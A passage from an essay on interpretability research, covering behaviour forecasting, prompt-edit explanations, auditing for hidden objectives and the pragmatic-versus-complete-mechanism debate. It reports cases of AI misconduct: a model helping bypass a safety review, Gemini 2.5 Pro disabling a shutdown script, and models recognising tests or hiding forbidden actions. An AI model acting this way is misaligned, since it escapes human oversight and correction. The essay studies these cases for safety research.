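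Huang and colleagues compared methods by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. On familiar inputs, the new methods did about as well as the model's own confidence in its answers, or slightly better. They clearly beat earlier methods on unfamiliar inputs, and counterfactual simulation improved the average score by 13.84%. The earlier methods included probes that detect signs of a correct answer in the activations without using information about what those activations do.

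This is encouraging for anyone hoping to avoid a full circuit account. The researchers needed only a few variables and their locations, and for the more open-ended tasks they knew just part of the mechanism. But the method has to run the model on the new input, so it gives a warning at the time rather than a forecast, and it doesn't predict which mistake the model will make. If the network encoded the wrong side for the cheese and then followed that encoding as usual, the mouse would make the same turn in the familiar mazes, and the method would wrongly report a success.

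### Explanations scored by the edits they predict

When asked to explain a piece of code, the language model Gemma-3-27B wrote that a random-number function returns values from 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the function's parameters were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The explanation "the parameter names misled it" is short and includes nothing about the network, yet it predicts which changes will prevent the error.

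In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collected 30 responses to each. An AI investigator then picked out unexpected behaviour and tried 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to see what drove it, for about one or two dollars per investigation. In one case, a model had helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review. The investigator traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold", so wording that developers use to describe good character had contributed to the misconduct.

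To test interpretability tools, the researchers then turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. A claim counted as true if the edit had moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had moved it by at most 15. The false claims were hard to dismiss because the investigator had thought each of those edits promising enough to try. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the probability that each claim was true, given either the conversation alone or the conversation plus the output of a tool that reads activations. The tools were a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder and an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

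None of the tools improved the forecasts for either model the researchers studied. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as forecasters, and after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool. The tools did affect the forecasts, but misleading outputs cancelled out the helpful ones. The outputs usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but seldom the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder's passages explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims in which there was one.

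The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find some planted objectives, although on AuditBench they added little beyond what auditors could learn by talking to the model. A planted objective is often odd and hidden from the transcript, so even a list of topics from these tools can reveal it. In ordinary conversations, the topics are already visible in the transcript, and the forecaster needs to know which of them matters.

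This result may be compatible with the success of counterfactual simulation, because the two studies used internal information differently. Karvonen and colleagues let the forecaster read activations but not change them, because a forecaster that could intervene might simply approximate the experiment it was supposed to predict. Huang and colleagues used interventions, first to find out what a variable does and then to check that it was still doing it. The studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that internal detail helps with prediction mainly when researchers have established its causal role.

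A system can also learn to predict behaviour without producing a readable description. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer yes or no to claims about the models' own behaviour, their forecasts improved on new investigations and on prompts from a different source. Training the models to write explanations gave mixed results.

### Whether to keep looking for complete mechanisms

If short descriptions and a few well-tested variables are enough to predict most of a network's behaviour, a complete account of the network may not be worth the effort. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took this view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025), which argues that the field's useful results came from very incomplete understanding and that near-complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach. The team now picks a safety problem, finds a measurable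 task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

One research team worked on sparse autoencoders for much of 2024. It judged progress partly by how closely the autoencoders reproduced a network's activations, but it was unclear what a somewhat smaller error meant. Practical tasks were more informative. The researchers had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but it mostly didn't. They still recommend sparse autoencoders for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

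Simple methods had meanwhile solved real problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests, but it had often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for this recognition from its activations, it behaved in misaligned ways about 8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that the cause was a conflict between its instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, rather than a drive for self-preservation. They added a sentence saying that shutdown took absolute precedence, and Gemini then complied every time.

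Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026. The company's interpretability team had aimed to break networks down into understandable components and describe how these interact to produce behaviour. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to research that describes models at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, so people who monitor only its text may miss more. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. The team also hopes to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

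Some researchers think this emphasis on usefulness will slow down science. A reader of the DeepMind post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical essay, adds that if every method is judged against easier alternatives that ignore a network's internals, researchers will keep the methods that perform best, whether or not they produce understanding. Nanda and colleagues partly agree. They want some of the field to keep pursuing basic science, but they expect that it already attracts more people than its value justifies because it suits researchers' tastes.

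The strongest argument for seeking complete mechanisms is that they could help predict behaviour nobody has seen. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that developers who don't understand a model's internal mechanisms can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and therefore struggle to rule it out. Stand-in tasks help only to the extent that they resemble the real problem. Nanda and colleagues themselves give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a badly chosen test and still miss strategic deception.

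Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe the hope of reading a network like a computer program, with an account of each part that holds in every context, including for inputs nobody has tried. They also study an obstacle to this. Because a network represents many features in limited space, two features that never occur together can still have a strong but useless connection. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found many connections that went unused across millions of tokens. Someone searching for a hidden objective would have to work out whether an unused connection is a harmless by-product of the limited space or affects behaviour only in rare situations.

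In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) thinks interpreting neural networks is much easier than most researchers believe. Most assume that single neurons mix unrelated concepts and that they must untangle a network before they can study it. The standard example is a neuron in an image network that responds to both cats and cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron responses have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

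Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Cammarata's and Hilton's estimates may be compatible, because knowing each neuron's job is only a first step towards knowing how billions of connections produce a decision. The maze agent's cheese channels also had clear jobs but accounted for only part of its behaviour. Still, if Cammarata is right, the effort $K$ needed for a detailed account will fall, and such an account will be worth producing for more purposes.

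### Choosing a level for a purpose

To forecast what a system will do in a new setting, people usually need a short description of its behaviour and a list of the conditions in which that description fails. They should test the description where those conditions change. For example, they could test "it goes to the corner unless the cheese is near" by moving the cheese a little farther away each time. If researchers have also located a variable that the behaviour depends on, they can check whether the system still uses it. A full circuit account would take far longer to build, and forecasters would have to simplify it before using it.

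Finding the cause of an incident requires more detail about a single case. The investigator has to know which features of the situation, if different, would have prevented the behaviour. If the incident can be recreated, the investigator can find this out easily by editing the prompt, which was enough in the Gemini shutdown case. Internal evidence becomes valuable when the model's text contains no clue. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, a research digest, reports that a natural language autoencoder put Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those, the model had never mentioned being tested. The tool gave readings of up to 4% on ordinary conversations, so results only just above 5% are weak evidence. Neither method shows how training produced the tendency, which developers need to know to prevent it in the next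 model.

Ruling out a hidden objective requires the most detailed description, because it is a claim about every input. If a model would act on such an objective in a fraction $p$ of conversations, the chance that it never does so in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. After passing 3,000 tests, the model could still act on the objective in as many as one in a thousand conversations, or a thousand times a day if it has a million conversations daily. Even this limit assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model can't recognise them.

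An internal account could predict behaviour better only if it covered everything that can influence the model's actions. A combined causal model may give no internal account for some inputs, and natural language autoencoders fail to reproduce 20 to 40% of the variation in activations. A hidden objective could be in what these methods leave out. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says researchers won't realistically understand enough to give the "robust guarantees" that some people want.

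A search that finds nothing can still lower the probability of a hidden objective. Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance of one, and that the search would detect it 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then reduces the probability to

$$\frac{0.1\times0.4}{0.1\times0.4+0.9}\approx 4\%$$

The 60% figure would have to come from tests on planted objectives. If objectives that arise in ordinary training are harder to find, the true probability that one is present after a clean result is higher than estimated.
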